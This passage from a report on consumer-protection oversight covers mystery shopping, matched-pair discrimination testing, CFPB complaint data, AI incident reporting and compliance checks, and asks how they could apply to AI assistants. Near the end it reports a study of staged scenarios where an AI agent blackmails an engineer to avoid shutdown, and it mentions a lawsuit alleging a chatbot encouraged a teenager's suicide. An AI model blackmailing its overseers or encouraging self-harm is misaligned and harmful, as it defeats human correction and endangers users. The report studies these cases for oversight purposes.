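EIOPA went back to the national authorities to look for causes and published its findings in May 2026. In many cases the seller had a more suitable product but did not offer it, according to ΕΑΕΕ's *Follow* (2026), a circular from the Greek insurers' association. Sellers would usually have earned about the same commission on the better product, so commission did not seem to be the main reason, though EIOPA regards this evidence as only indicative. EIOPA pointed instead to poor training, sellers who did not understand the products, and ineffective compliance checks.

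A second exercise, in ten countries, will cover online sales of non-life insurance, such as motor or travel cover. EIOPA (2026) expects to publish the results in the first half of 2027. Shoppers on a website can save every page they see, so their reports should rely much less on memory. They may also encounter AI, since insurers increasingly use generative AI in chatbots and sales tools, according to Paperjam's *Buying insurance is still too complex for consumers, Eiopa warns*.

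### Two testers and one loan officer

Ordinary mystery shopping is poor at showing why something happened. EIOPA reported, for instance, that the standard fact sheet on a product helped shoppers understand the product. Of the shoppers who received a sheet, 70% said they had understood the product well enough, against 58% of those who did not. But sellers decided who got a sheet, and a seller who hands one over may also explain things better. To isolate the sheet's effect, a tester would have to vary whether shoppers receive it and keep the rest of the meeting the same.

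In a matched-pair test, two testers who are alike except for one trait, such as race, make the same request, and the investigator compares what they are told. In 2013 the CFPB, the US consumer finance bureau, used the method on BancorpSouth, a regional bank based in Mississippi. It sent pairs of testers, one Black and one white, to six branches in three states, according to the Justice Department, which brought the case against the bank jointly with the bureau. The testers in each pair posed as first-time home buyers and spoke to the same loan officer within ten days of each other.

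The Black tester always had slightly better finances, including a higher credit score, a higher income and less debt. Loan officers can legitimately treat a weaker borrower worse, so the bank could otherwise have used tiny differences between two profiles as an excuse. With this design, any purely financial reason for unequal treatment should have favoured the Black tester. The Justice Department and CFPB's *Complaint* describes what happened at four of the branches.

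| Branch | Black tester | White tester |
|---|---|---|
| Madison, Alabama | Heard that lenders normally want a credit score of 640; had 625 | Heard that the minimum is 620; had 622 |
| Birmingham, Alabama | Invited to call back about a house at $210,000 | Invited to call back about a house at $235,000 |
| Memphis, Tennessee | Loan estimate allowed debts of up to 50% of income | Loan estimate allowed debts of up to 52% of income |
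| Tupelo, Mississippi | Heard that it was wise to get a good estate agent | Received the names and contact details of three agents |

In the Madison visits, a single tester who was told the minimum was 640 would have learned very little, because that might have been the bank's rule. Even if the tester had checked and found that the real minimum was 620, the loan officer might have misremembered it and told everyone 640. The white tester's visit nine days later makes both explanations unlikely, because the same officer gave the correct figure to someone with a lower score.

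It does not rule out every other explanation. The officer may have looked up the rule in the meantime, or the two testers may have come across differently in ways unrelated to race. People's behaviour also varies from day to day. If race made no difference and each pair was equally likely to favour either tester, all four pairs would still favour the white tester one time in 16. For all six pairs, the chance would be one in 64, but the complaint gives no details for the other two branches.

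A conversation also contains dozens of details to compare, so an investigator who reads two transcripts looking for any difference will nearly always find one. With only a few pairs, it is hard to tell whether an apparent pattern is real or appears only because the investigator compared so many details.

The agencies also had a recording of a 2012 internal meeting in which a manager told staff to turn down applications from minorities within 21 days, a deadline that did not apply to white applicants. They analysed the bank's loan data for 2011 to 2013 as well, and found that Black applicants for standard first mortgages were refused 2.2 times as often as they would have been if they had been white. The testers and the recorded manager dealt with the Mortgage Department, but the loan data came from the Community Banking Department, which made its lending decisions separately.

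BancorpSouth agreed to a $10.6 million settlement in 2016. The CFPB listed the terms in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau And Department Of Justice Action Requires Bancorpsouth*: $4 million for subsidised loans in minority neighbourhoods of Memphis, $2.78 million for Black customers whom the bank had refused or overcharged, a $3 million penalty, and at least $800,000 for advertising and community programmes. The whole sum cannot be credited to the testers' handful of visits, because they did not examine a large part of the case, the allegation that the bank had avoided minority neighbourhoods. A settlement is also not a court's finding that the bank broke the law. Still, this was the first time the CFPB had used testers to support an allegation of discrimination.

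### Fifty pairs

The CFPB and the Justice Department later used enough matched pairs to allow some statistical analysis. In 2023 they sent 50 pairs of testers to ask about small business loans at bank branches in two counties, one near New York and one near Washington. The agencies picked the branches at random from those of 23 large banks and sent only one pair to each, to make staff less likely to notice the test. The two testers in a pair were of the same sex, and the Black tester again had slightly better finances. The CFPB published the results in *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024).

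Testers secretly recorded every visit and filled in a survey straight afterwards. The researchers could check the survey answers against the recordings, which is useful because a tester who expects worse treatment may be quicker to perceive it.

The researchers chose their measures and wrote down their predictions before looking at any data. They expected Black testers to receive less encouragement to apply, hear more about products they had not asked for, get poorer service and face more requests for information. They also calculated from earlier research that 50 pairs would give them at least an 80% chance of detecting differences of the size they expected.

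The predictions held in two of the four areas. Bank staff encouraged 40% of white testers and 23% of Black testers to apply, according to My Compliance Resource's *CFPB Study Finds Differential Treatment in Small Business Lending Markets*. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases Study on Differential Treatment of Black and White Small Business* (2024) reports that staff discussed products the testers had not requested, such as credit cards, with 39% of white testers and 59% of Black testers. The study did not find that Black testers fared worse in service quality or requests for information.

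Even 50 pairs give an imprecise estimate. If the two groups are treated as separate samples, the 20-point gap in unrequested products has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the gap probably exists but could be very small or twice as large. The CFPB warns against applying the results to the wider market or to any one bank. Its testers were also clearly creditworthy, and earlier research has found more discrimination against borrowers who only just qualify, so the study may understate the discrimination those borrowers face. For comparison, a national study of housing discrimination in 2012 used more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas, enough to analyse regions and ethnic groups separately.

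### Designing the same test for an AI assistant

Matched-pair tests should be easier to run on a chatbot than in a bank. Researchers have long sent landlords and employers pairs of letters that differ only in the sender's name, because letters are cheap and, unlike people, can be made otherwise identical. A tester can do the same with messages to an assistant, and later persona tests of chatbots build on this idea. Since an assistant's answers vary by chance, one pair of conversations proves as little as one pair of visits. To measure a gap like the 20 points above to within five points, a tester would need about 740 conversations on each side. That many bank visits would be far too expensive, but software could easily hold that many short conversations.

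The FSA's method is harder to copy because it depends on an ordinary customer with a real problem. Hiding the sponsor would also now take more than a discreet shopper. If testers ask about the same £30,000 from hundreds of accounts registered at a regulator's offices, the provider can work out who is asking. Testers would do better to use ordinary accounts in the consumer app, and the shoppers need not know which authority is sponsoring the test.

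Suppose a mystery shopper has £30,000 to invest and really owes £9,000 on credit cards, but will mention the debt only if the assistant asks. An assistant that recommends a fund in its first reply has made the same mistake as the human advisers who asked too little, even if the fund is sensible. A tester who puts every relevant fact into the first message would miss this mistake. Real shoppers are slow and inconsistent, so an authority might use them to find out what goes wrong, then use scripted versions of the same request to measure how often it happens.

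The conversation is easy to record because it is already in writing. The shopper should also save the rest of the screen, such as warnings, links and product suggestions, because these affect what a customer concludes.

People who know the subject should grade the advice, rather than the shoppers. EIOPA's shoppers often could not tell whether they had received advice at all, and an assistant that writes fluently and sympathetically may be even harder for a customer to judge. The graders need to read the whole exchange, preferably without knowing which company's assistant produced it. Having two of them grade some of the same conversations separately would show how much the result depends on the grader.

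These tests also need a standard written before the first conversation. The FSA could use rules that banks already had to follow, and the CFPB's researchers committed to four predictions. No such rules exist for much of what people ask an assistant, so the authority would have to decide in advance which questions the assistant must ask, which recommendations count as unsuitable and how to handle unclear cases. In the investment example, it might decide that any recommendation made without asking about debts is a failure. If the graders decide that only after reading 200 conversations, the provider can fairly object that they chose the rule to fit the result.

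## Complaint databases and AI incident reports

Sweeps and mystery shopping find problems that somebody has planned to look for, while complaints cover whatever customers decide to report. The CFPB has collected complaints since 2011, and its records show that they can be useful but that complaint counts are easy to misread.

### A complaint's route through the CFPB

Suppose a bank charges a customer a fee she never agreed to. She fills in the CFPB's complaint form, choosing the product and the type of problem, and describes what happened. In 2025 the CFPB forwarded 97% of complaints to the company within a day, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). The bank usually has 15 days to respond, but can take up to 60 if it first sends an interim explanation. It may report that it paid her, gave her some other relief, such as correcting a record, or only explained its position.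 It can also return the complaint if, for example, it suspects fraud or has no record of her as a customer.

Companies closed 53% of the year's complaints with an explanation alone and 37% with relief other than money. Fewer than 1% of complaints ended in a payment, but 12% of credit card complaints did. Companies reported paying a total of $104.8 million, a figure nobody has verified. People who complained about checking and savings accounts received 57% of the money but filed only 1.6% of the complaints. The number of complaints about a product is therefore a poor guide to how much money its customers recover.

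The CFPB uses complaints to decide where to act, and outsiders have used them too. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly*, describes how customers' own accounts repeatedly helped ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, spot larger problems. In one, a customer accused a lender of loan-sharking. A reporter can follow up a story like that even if no one else has reported the same thing.

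### Why the number keeps doubling

| Year | Complaints the CFPB received |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

Most of this growth came from complaints about credit reports, the records that lenders use to judge borrowers. These complaints made up 88% of the 2025 total and had increased more than 37-fold since 2019. All other complaints grew about fourfold, from roughly 198,000 to 829,000.

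The number of complaints is still rising. *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the CFPB sent companies almost 5.4 million complaints from January to September 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. Both figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The CFPB's annual report gives a higher figure for 2025, nearly 6 million, probably because it includes complaints that companies returned.

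In June 2026 the CFPB listed several causes. It said credit repair companies, which charge people to get bad entries removed from their credit reports, were using complaints as a business tool. It also cited social media influencers who urged their followers to complain, and AI tools that could file complaints for some people. The annual report put it more strongly, claiming that AI agents "empower bad actors" to flood the system with complaints.

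Companies returned about 470,000 complaints in 2025, or 8% of those they received, because they suspected fraud. These returns are weaker evidence of fraud than their number suggests, because one national credit reporting agency made more than 90% of them. All the other companies combined, including its two main rivals, made fewer than 47,000. That agency may have attracted far more fraud, or it may have been quicker to classify complaints as suspected fraud. The CFPB has found that companies interpreted the response categories differently.

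Some of the extra complaints also led to corrections. The three national agencies closed 2.1 million complaints with relief other than money in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024, and reported correcting or deleting more inaccurate entries.

GAO asked the CFPB how it maintained and analysed the data, and the CFPB referred the auditors to public information. GAO judged from the published reports that the data were reliable enough to describe trends in the number and type of complaints, but this doesn't show how many of the complaints are genuine.

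### Four ways to double a count

The number of complaints depends on how many people use a service, what share of them it harms and what share of those people complain. Suppose an AI assistant has a million users in a year and harms 1% of them, and 2% of the people harmed complain to an authority. The authority receives 200 complaints. If it receives 400 the next year, the number of users, the share harmed or the share of those harmed who complain could have doubled.

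| What changed | Users | Share harmed | People harmed | Share of those who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| More users | 2 million | 1% | 20,000 | 2% | 400 |
| Easier filing | 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 4% | 400 |
| More harm | 1 million | 2% | 20,000 | 2% | 400 |
| Much easier filing, less harm | 1 million | 0.5% | 5,000 | 8% | 400 |

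In the last row, the service has become twice as safe while its complaints have doubled. If the provider discloses its number of users, the authority can calculate complaints per million users and see whether growth in use explains the rise. To distinguish easier filing from greater harm, the authority needs other data, such as a survey asking a random sample of users whether anything went wrong and whether they reported it.

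The CFPB's state figures show the same difficulty. Georgia produced about 22 times as many complaints per resident as Vermont in 2025. Leaving out complaints about credit reports reduces the ratio to about eight. Georgians may have more trouble with financial companies, or more of them may use credit repair firms, and the counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that complaints rose by 108% from 2024 to 2025, while payments to customers rose by only 12%, from $93.5 million to about $105 million. The slower growth in payments is weak evidence that harm grew slowly, since complaints about credit reports rarely lead to payments even when the report is wrong.

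### Who complains, and what their complaints predict

Most people who lose money to fraud never tell an authority. Keith Anderson, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), found in survey data published in 2021 that only 4.8% of victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints. If all victims were equally likely to complain, an authority could multiply its number of complaints by about 20 to estimate the number of victims.

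But some groups complain less than others. Devesh Raval, also at the FTC, compared where complaints came from with where victims in several of the agency's cases lived. Areas with large Black or Hispanic populations produced fewer complaints per victim. An authority that sent investigators wherever complaints were most common would neglect those areas.

Taylor Begley and Amiyatosh Purnanandam found more complaints to the CFPB in areas with lower incomes and more minority residents, and interpreted this as a sign of worse service. If victims in these areas are also less likely to complain, as in Raval's cases, the gap in service may be wider than the complaints indicate. This is plausible but not established, because the two studies cover different products.

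It is harder to say whether complaints predict enforcement. The CFPB uses complaints to decide where to look, so a company's complaint count would be linked to later enforcement even if complaints were no better than chance at identifying offenders. A fairer test would examine randomly chosen companies and compare the findings with earlier complaints. Complaints can also miss serious misconduct, as they did at Santander.

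Publishing complaints seems to affect customers' choices. Yiwei Dou and Yongoh Roh compared mortgage applications before and after the CFPB began publishing mortgage complaints, and found that applications fell more at banks with more complaints in the local market. This gives banks a commercial reason to treat customers better, but it does not prove that they did. A bank could also reduce its published complaints by settling them early or persuading customers to complain to the bank first.

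### The database since 2025

The CFPB has made complaining harder and removed part of the public record. In February 2026 it began showing people a warning before they file, telling them to take credit report errors to the reporting agency first. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), which objects to the warnings, says that people complaining about mortgages or debt collectors see them too. The CFPB later required people who open an account to verify an email address and a mobile phone number. These changes may have stopped some false complaints, but the total number of complaints kept rising, and nobody has published an estimate of how many people with genuine complaints gave up.

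On 14 August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing new written accounts of customers' complaints, along with its charts of the complaint data. It argued that the accounts were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and could unfairly damage companies' reputations. It moved existing accounts to an online reading room and still shares complaints with other agencies. Other details remain public, including the company, product, issue and type of response, according to Cobalt Intelligence's *CFPB pulls 3M complaint narratives*, a newsletter for lenders.

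The CFPB is right that customers' written accounts make poor statistics, but the complaint counts, which remain public, come from the same people and have the same weakness. The written accounts at least let outsiders look for copied complaints and see what a customer was alleging. Pluta (2026), in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, argues that removing them hurts consumers.

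The CFPB also has fewer people to act on the complaints it receives. Its staff fell by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. It closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of companies and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It has started one new case since it changed its priorities, compared with between 8 and 56 a year in earlier years. *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (Berry, 2026) reports that a plan to cut the workforce by another 67% is on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director. Even a well-designed database does little to change companies' behaviour if no examiner follows up the complaints.

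### Complaints written with AI

Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford estimated in 2025 that AI had helped to write about 18% of the text in financial complaints by late 2024. They used several hundred thousand complaints to the CFPB. Their method compares how often certain words appear in the complaints with how often they appear in human and AI writing. It estimates the overall share quite well but does not identify which complaints a person wrote alone.

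The share of AI-assisted complaints doesn't show how many are honest. Someone who writes poor English may use an AI assistant to describe a real overcharge clearly, and a credit repair firm may use the same assistant to send a thousand false disputes. The Stanford group found slightly more AI-assisted text in places with lower education levels, which fits the idea that AI helps people who would otherwise struggle to complain but doesn't rule out abuse in those places.

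A more recent claim has less evidence behind it. *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) reports researcher Chris Schmitz's view that ordinary people using AI, not fraudsters, caused a fivefold rise in complaints by September 2026. The article gives no method for telling the two groups apart. Outsiders can no longer check this by repeating the Stanford analysis on the newest complaints, because the CFPB has stopped publishing the text.

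An office that took complaints about AI services would probably receive large numbers of near-identical complaints too. It could group them and count the people complaining as well as the submissions. But it should be cautious about discarding the groups, because a hundred people who use the same assistant to write about the same fault may send a hundred very similar letters.

### Incident databases and reporting duties for AI

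AI has no close equivalent of the CFPB's system, in which a public body forwards each user's complaint to the company and expects an answer. Several narrower arrangements do some of this.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which an AI system reportedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, and editors decide whether to include it, usually based on press reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort news articles about AI incidents.

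The EU and California rely on the law instead. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to an authority about a suspected breach of the Act. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models.

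| Arrangement | Who reports | What triggers a report | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, subject to editors' approval | Harm or near-harm involving AI | All cases; the total passed 1,000 in 2025 |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | Articles about actual or possible harm | All cases; monthly totals have reached the hundreds |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of vital infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | No public register |
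| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | Grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act | No public register |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers; the public can also report | Mainly catastrophic harm, or injury from stolen or uncontrolled models | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 |

Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The CFPB received about 28,000 times that many complaints in 2025. The comparison is almost useless for judging the relative safety of AI and banking, because an AI's wrong answer about a refund rarely makes the news and so rarely enters the database. The growth in incidents is just as hard to interpret, since more people were using AI and more journalists were writing about it.

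Reports under Article 73 will contain better evidence on grave cases, because providers have access to their own records. A provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of an incident, or within ten if someone may have died as a result. But amendments to the Act in 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, so few reports can exist yet. Most general AI assistants also fall outside the high-risk category, though providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

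Anyone who suspects a breach of the EU AI Act can complain under Article 85, but bad advice from an AI system may not be a breach. The authority that receives a complaint only has to take it into account in its work. The Act doesn't require the authority to get an answer from the company for the person who complained.

Another California law covers companion chatbots, which offer friendship or emotional support. From July 2027, their operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish data from the reports. A rise could mean that more users were in distress or that the chatbot had become better at recognising distress, so the figure needs to be interpreted with the same care as a complaint count.

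### Harms that never become complaints

People can only complain about problems they notice. A customer can see an unexpected fee on a statement, but a person whose assistant recommends an expensive loan has no second answer to compare it with. Bias in an assistant's advice would be as hard for one user to detect as bias at BancorpSouth was for a single tester, especially if each answer sounded reasonable.

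Even a user who notices an error may not know which company to name. The CFPB's system works because a complaint identifies a company that can look up the customer. If an airline's chatbot misstates the refund rule, the customer will name the airline, which may not know whether its own instructions or the model caused the error. An AI complaints office could require the deployer to answer the customer and report technical faults to the model's provider. It would also need to record which model each deployer uses. Otherwise, 50 complaints about 50 businesses could look like isolated mistakes when they share one cause.

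Some people are harmed by a system they never used. An employer's software may reject a job applicant who doesn't know it exists, and a stranger may use an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate. The CFPB lets companies return a complaint when they can't confirm a commercial relationship with the person who filed it. If an AI complaints office copied that rule, the provider of the image generator could send back the classmate's complaint because she was never its customer.

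### Finding what nobody thought to test

These gaps make complaints a bad way to measure prevalence, but complaints can still reveal harms that no tester had in mind, such as the foreigners' trouble with bank accounts described in the EBA's report. A sweep can't do this, because its questionnaire covers only the problems that the authorities expect.

With AI, an unexpected problem may come from a pattern of use that testers neglected. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him during months of conversation. The lawsuit does not prove what caused his death, but OpenAI acknowledged that month that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. A test made up of single questions would not reveal this weakness.

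Complaints about AI can also contain better evidence than complaints about a meeting at a bank, since the user may have the whole conversation. An authority could ask for it, remove personal details and send the user's messages to the same service many times. If the harmful answer appeared again in three of 100 attempts, the authority would have a rough failure rate for that request. If it never appeared again, the provider might have changed the system, or the answer might have depended on something in the user's account. The authority would then need the provider's records to find out why.

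## Whether repeated checks change conduct

An authority that has reproduced a harmful answer still has to get the service changed. Most of the evidence on whether checks lead to change comes from checks of shops and websites. Much of it is before-and-after figures, which are easy to collect but hard to interpret.

### The same websites sixteen months later

In May 2009 consumer authorities in 26 EU countries, Norway and Iceland checked 369 websites selling cameras, phones and other electronics. Only 163 (44%) complied with the law. The authorities then contacted traders at fault. By September 2010, 310 sites (84%) complied and 59 cases were still open, according to the European Commission's *Sweep Investigations. Frequently Asked Questions* (2010).

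Of the 206 sites that had failed the first check, 147 passed the second. Enforcement probably explains much of the improvement, since the authorities could fine a trader or have its site closed. But some traders corrected their sites before anyone contacted them, possibly because of the press coverage. The authorities also looked at the flagged sites more closely before acting, so a few may have passed the second time because the first checker was wrong. And if nobody rechecked the 163 sites that had passed, the number of passing sites could only go up.

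Hungary, Ireland and Norway also ordered goods from 21 sites and returned them. Only seven sites obeyed all the laws, and a main problem was late or missing refunds. A trader can correct its returns policy after a sweep and still fail to pay refunds, so the 84% doesn't show how many customers could get their money back.

The authorities checked electronics sellers again in 2014. This time 235 of 437 sites (54%) did not properly explain the right to a free repair or replacement, and enforcement again raised compliance to 82%, according to the European Commission's *Better application of EU guarantees in online shopping of electronics* (2015). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *E-commerce 'sweep'* describes another sweep, in which 63% of sites failed at first and 88% eventually complied. In January 2020 the Commission announced that two-thirds of nearly 500 online shops had failed, according to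 the law firm Bird & Bird's *"Sweep" of European websites*.

Initial compliance was roughly the same in each round. Sweeps seem to fix the sites that authorities check but have much less effect on the rest of the market. The comparison is rough because the rules, questions and samples changed. In 2009, for instance, authorities chose more than 100 of the sites because of complaints, according to EUbusiness' *EU crackdown on websites selling consumer electronic goods* (2009). This probably made the first result worse than the market average.

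### Thirteen-year-olds and violent games

From 2000, the FTC sent children aged 13 to 16 into American shops and cinemas to try to buy things that the entertainment industry had rated for older customers. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Survey | Games rated M (17 and over) | Cinema tickets, R-rated films | DVDs, R-rated films | CDs with a parental warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 46% | – | 85% |
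| 2003 | 69% | 36% | 81% | 83% |
| 2009 | 20% | 28% | 54% | 72% |
| 2010–11 | 13% | 33% | 38% | 64% |
| 2012 | 13% | 24% | 30% | 47% |

Game sales fell even though the ratings were voluntary and a shop that sold the game had broken no law that the FTC could enforce. The FTC did, however, publish results for each big chain. In 2005, FTC shoppers succeeded in buying games at 35% of national sellers and 63% of regional or local ones, for an overall rate of 42%. The FTC's game results for 2010–11 list only six national chains, so the fairer comparison is between the 35% for national sellers in 2005 and 13% in 2010–11.

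Shops also faced pressure from sources other than the FTC's visits. The Los Angeles Times' *Survey: Fewer Kids Able to Buy Mature Games* reported that state and federal lawmakers were pushing to ban such sales. The board that rates the games also worked with retailers on store policies and sent in its own mystery shoppers twice a year, according to ESRB's *FTC: ESRB Has Most Effective Ratings Enforcement*.

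The results for Target, a large chain, suggest that these other pressures mattered. The FTC found that in 2012 Target's staff refused all 37 attempts to buy an M-rated game but sold R-rated DVDs in 51% of attempts. The FTC was checking both products, so its visits alone can't explain the gap. The rating board's audits might explain it, but they are also a form of monitoring, more frequent than the FTC's and backed by the industry's own rules.

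### Tobacco, alcohol and what the tests miss

The Synar Amendment, a US law, requires states to enforce the ban on selling tobacco to minors and to send underage buyers into a sample of shops every year. The share of shops that sold to these buyers fell from 40.1% in 1997 to 8.5% in 2011 and was 9.6% in 2018, according to *Evidence of the Synar Program's Success*, a page from SAMHSA, the federal health agency that runs the programme.

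The gains can reverse. In North Dakota, the rate rose from 5.7% in 2020 to 16.6% in 2024, according to North Dakota Health and Human Services' *Abstract*. But the state's rate had dropped from 17.9% to 3.5% between 2015 and 2016, so a single year's figure is weak evidence.

In *Enforcement of underage sales laws as a predictor of daily smoking*, DiFranza, Savageau and Fletcher (2009) tested whether fewer young people smoke where shops sell less often to test buyers. They compared 16,244 American pupils, mostly aged 15 to 17, across states with different compliance records. Each extra percentage point of compliance by shops was associated with 2% lower odds of daily smoking. They credited better compliance between 1997 and 2003 with cutting the odds by 20.8%, and higher prices with cutting them by 47%. The compliance estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 1% to 4% per point, which compounds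 to a total reduction of between about 10% and 35%. States where smoking is less accepted may have both stricter shops and fewer young smokers, though the result held after the researchers allowed for price, which they treat as a sign of a state's attitude to tobacco.

An earlier study of six Massachusetts communities, three of which enforced the law against selling tobacco to minors, was less encouraging. After two years, 82% of shops in the enforcing communities refused to sell to minors, against 45% in the others. Yet teenagers in the enforcing communities reported that buying tobacco had become only slightly harder, and they smoked as much as before. A few shops that still sell to minors, or an older friend, can supply many teenagers. DiFranza and colleagues reply that the effect on smoking may take several years to appear. Either way, a provider's better score on an authority's test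 would be weak evidence that users suffer less harm.

Effects on shops can also fade quickly. Wagenaar, Toomey and Erickson (2005), in *Preventing youth access to alcohol*, followed alcohol sellers over time and found that police checks mainly affected the establishments they visited. A check made a shop 17% less likely to sell to minors immediately afterwards, 11% less likely after two weeks and 3% less likely after two months, according to UF Health's *Police alcohol checks put sales to teens on ice*. In bars the effect was still 11% after two months. Many communities ran checks once a year or less, so for most of the year a typical shop would have behaved as if it had not been checked.

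### Checked and unchecked shops in Stockholm

*Compliance Checks Decrease Cigarette Sales Rates to Pseudo-Underaged Mystery Shoppers* (Feltmann, Gripenberg and Elgán, 2022) reports a study with a comparison group. In June 2017 the researchers sent 18-year-olds who looked younger, without identification, to buy cigarettes in 13 municipalities around Stockholm. Six of the municipalities then ran their own checks. They warned all retailers that checks would take place, sent in a young-looking shopper, and discussed the result with the cashier, the manager and the owner. Swedish law does not let municipalities punish a shop on the basis of such a check. In June 2019 the researchers sent shoppers back to the same outlets, 257 of which they could test both times.

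| | Refused in 2017 | Refused in 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipalities with checks (142 outlets) | 70.4% | 95.8% | +25.4 points |
| Municipalities without (115 outlets) | 80.9% | 85.2% | +4.3 points |

The 21-point difference between the two changes is a better estimate of the effect than the 25-point rise, because it excludes improvement that was happening in shops everywhere. Four municipalities had finished their checks by autumn 2018, so the effect may last longer than it did with alcohol.

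The study is still not a randomised trial. One municipality that was supposed to run checks never did, and one in the comparison group ran them anyway. The researchers swapped the two municipalities between groups, so the final groups partly reflect which municipalities were keen to run checks. In 2019 all the buyers in the comparison group were male, and cashiers may treat young men and women differently. The checked shops also had more room to improve, though that doesn't explain why they ended up ten points ahead.

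### A randomised trial with illegal fish

The strongest evidence comes from fish markets in Chile, which bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, during its September breeding season. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the government to randomly assign inspections in September 2015. The trial covered 106 groups of vendors, each of which moves between markets on a fixed weekly schedule. Inspectors visited 83 groups and could seize the fish and impose a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings. Mystery shoppers who did not know which markets were due for inspection tried to buy hake in all of them. The researchers never told the government which vendors had sold it.

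Inspections cut the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points compared with markets that had none. That share also fell by 21 points in the markets without inspections. A before-and-after study of the inspected markets alone would have estimated an effect roughly twice as large, which is a good reason to be careful with the European and FTC figures.

Vendors also adapted. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to anyone who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August. Inspectors tended to accept this excuse, although many vendors admitted to the mystery shoppers that the fish was fresh. When these sales are included, the fall was 13 points, with a margin of error of about 17, so the inspections may not have reduced total sales.

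The researchers also varied the timetable. Where inspectors came on fixed days, all sales fell by 6 points, which could easily be chance. Where the days varied, sales fell by 19 points, and the difference between the two timetables is unlikely to be chance. Sales also appeared to fall more with weekly visits than with more frequent ones (16 points against 7), though that gap is small enough to be chance. The researchers think vendors learned the inspectors' habits sooner when visits were frequent.

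### When a breach pays

Economists usually explain such behaviour by assuming that a firm complies if *p* × *F* > *g*, where *p* is the firm's estimate of the chance of a penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty and *g* is the gain from the breach. The firm revises its estimate depending on whether inspectors visit.

If illegal hake earns a vendor an extra $20 a day and an inspector comes one day in seven on average, the $200 fine works out to about $29 a day, and selling doesn't pay. If the vendor can hide the fish, losing $3 a day in business but halving the chance that an inspector finds it, the expected fine drops to about $14. Breaking the law then costs about $17 a day, less than the $20 it earns, so the vendor sells. To prevent this, the government would have to raise the fine above $238 or have inspectors look inside the coolers where the fish is hidden.

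The condition fits deliberate breaches better than mistakes. A Stockholm cashier who forgot to ask for identification gained little by it, and refusals there rose without any penalty. When a chatbot misstates a refund rule, that is usually a mistake too, and the deployer may correct it as soon as somebody points it out. Penalties matter more when the fault earns money or is expensive to repair. *g* then includes the cost of the repair, which for an AI model could mean retraining and new tests.

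### Naming the firm

Bad publicity can be part of the penalty. In 2013, the FSA published the results of its mystery shopping of investment advice at six banks and building societies, but did not name them. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, a statutory body that advised the regulator, objected the same day in *More transparency needed to break the cycle of bank misselling says Panel* (2013). The panel pointed out that earlier reviews had found similar problems, and called for the firms to be named and for tougher sanctions. It argued that anonymity kept customers "in the dark" and gave them no chance to take their business elsewhere.

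One reason to keep firms anonymous is the small sample. The FSA made about 38 visits to each of the six firms, too few to rank them fairly, and a newspaper would certainly have ranked them if the FSA had named them. A first result may also be wrong, and the firm has not yet had a chance to answer it. In the 2009 electronics sweep, only Iceland, Latvia and Norway published the names of the websites at the first stage.

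Other authorities name firms routinely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s searchable database of tobacco inspections includes shops where inspectors found nothing wrong. The FTC published the number of visits to each chain next to the result, which helps readers judge how precise the result is. At one cinema chain in 2010–11, its shoppers got into R-rated films in 5 of 11 attempts (45%). With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 72%.

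It is hard to tell how much naming offenders changes conduct by itself. The review *Preventing Smoking in Young People* reports that in one part of Australia, the share of shops selling tobacco to minors fell from 30.8% in 1994 to 8.1% in May 1996, around the time of several well-publicised prosecutions. But the authorities were also fining shops and running an education campaign, so publicity was only one of three possible causes.

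For AI services, an authority could first send each provider its own results and allow it time to reply and fix problems, then repeat the test and publish providers' names with the number of conversations tested. This would address most objections to naming providers. Every provider would also know exactly what to fix before the second test.

### Repairing the answer or the cause

A provider whose model fails a test can look for the cause or train the model on the questions it got wrong. Anthropic tried both on its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts with staged scenes in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved 22% of the time across three such scenes.

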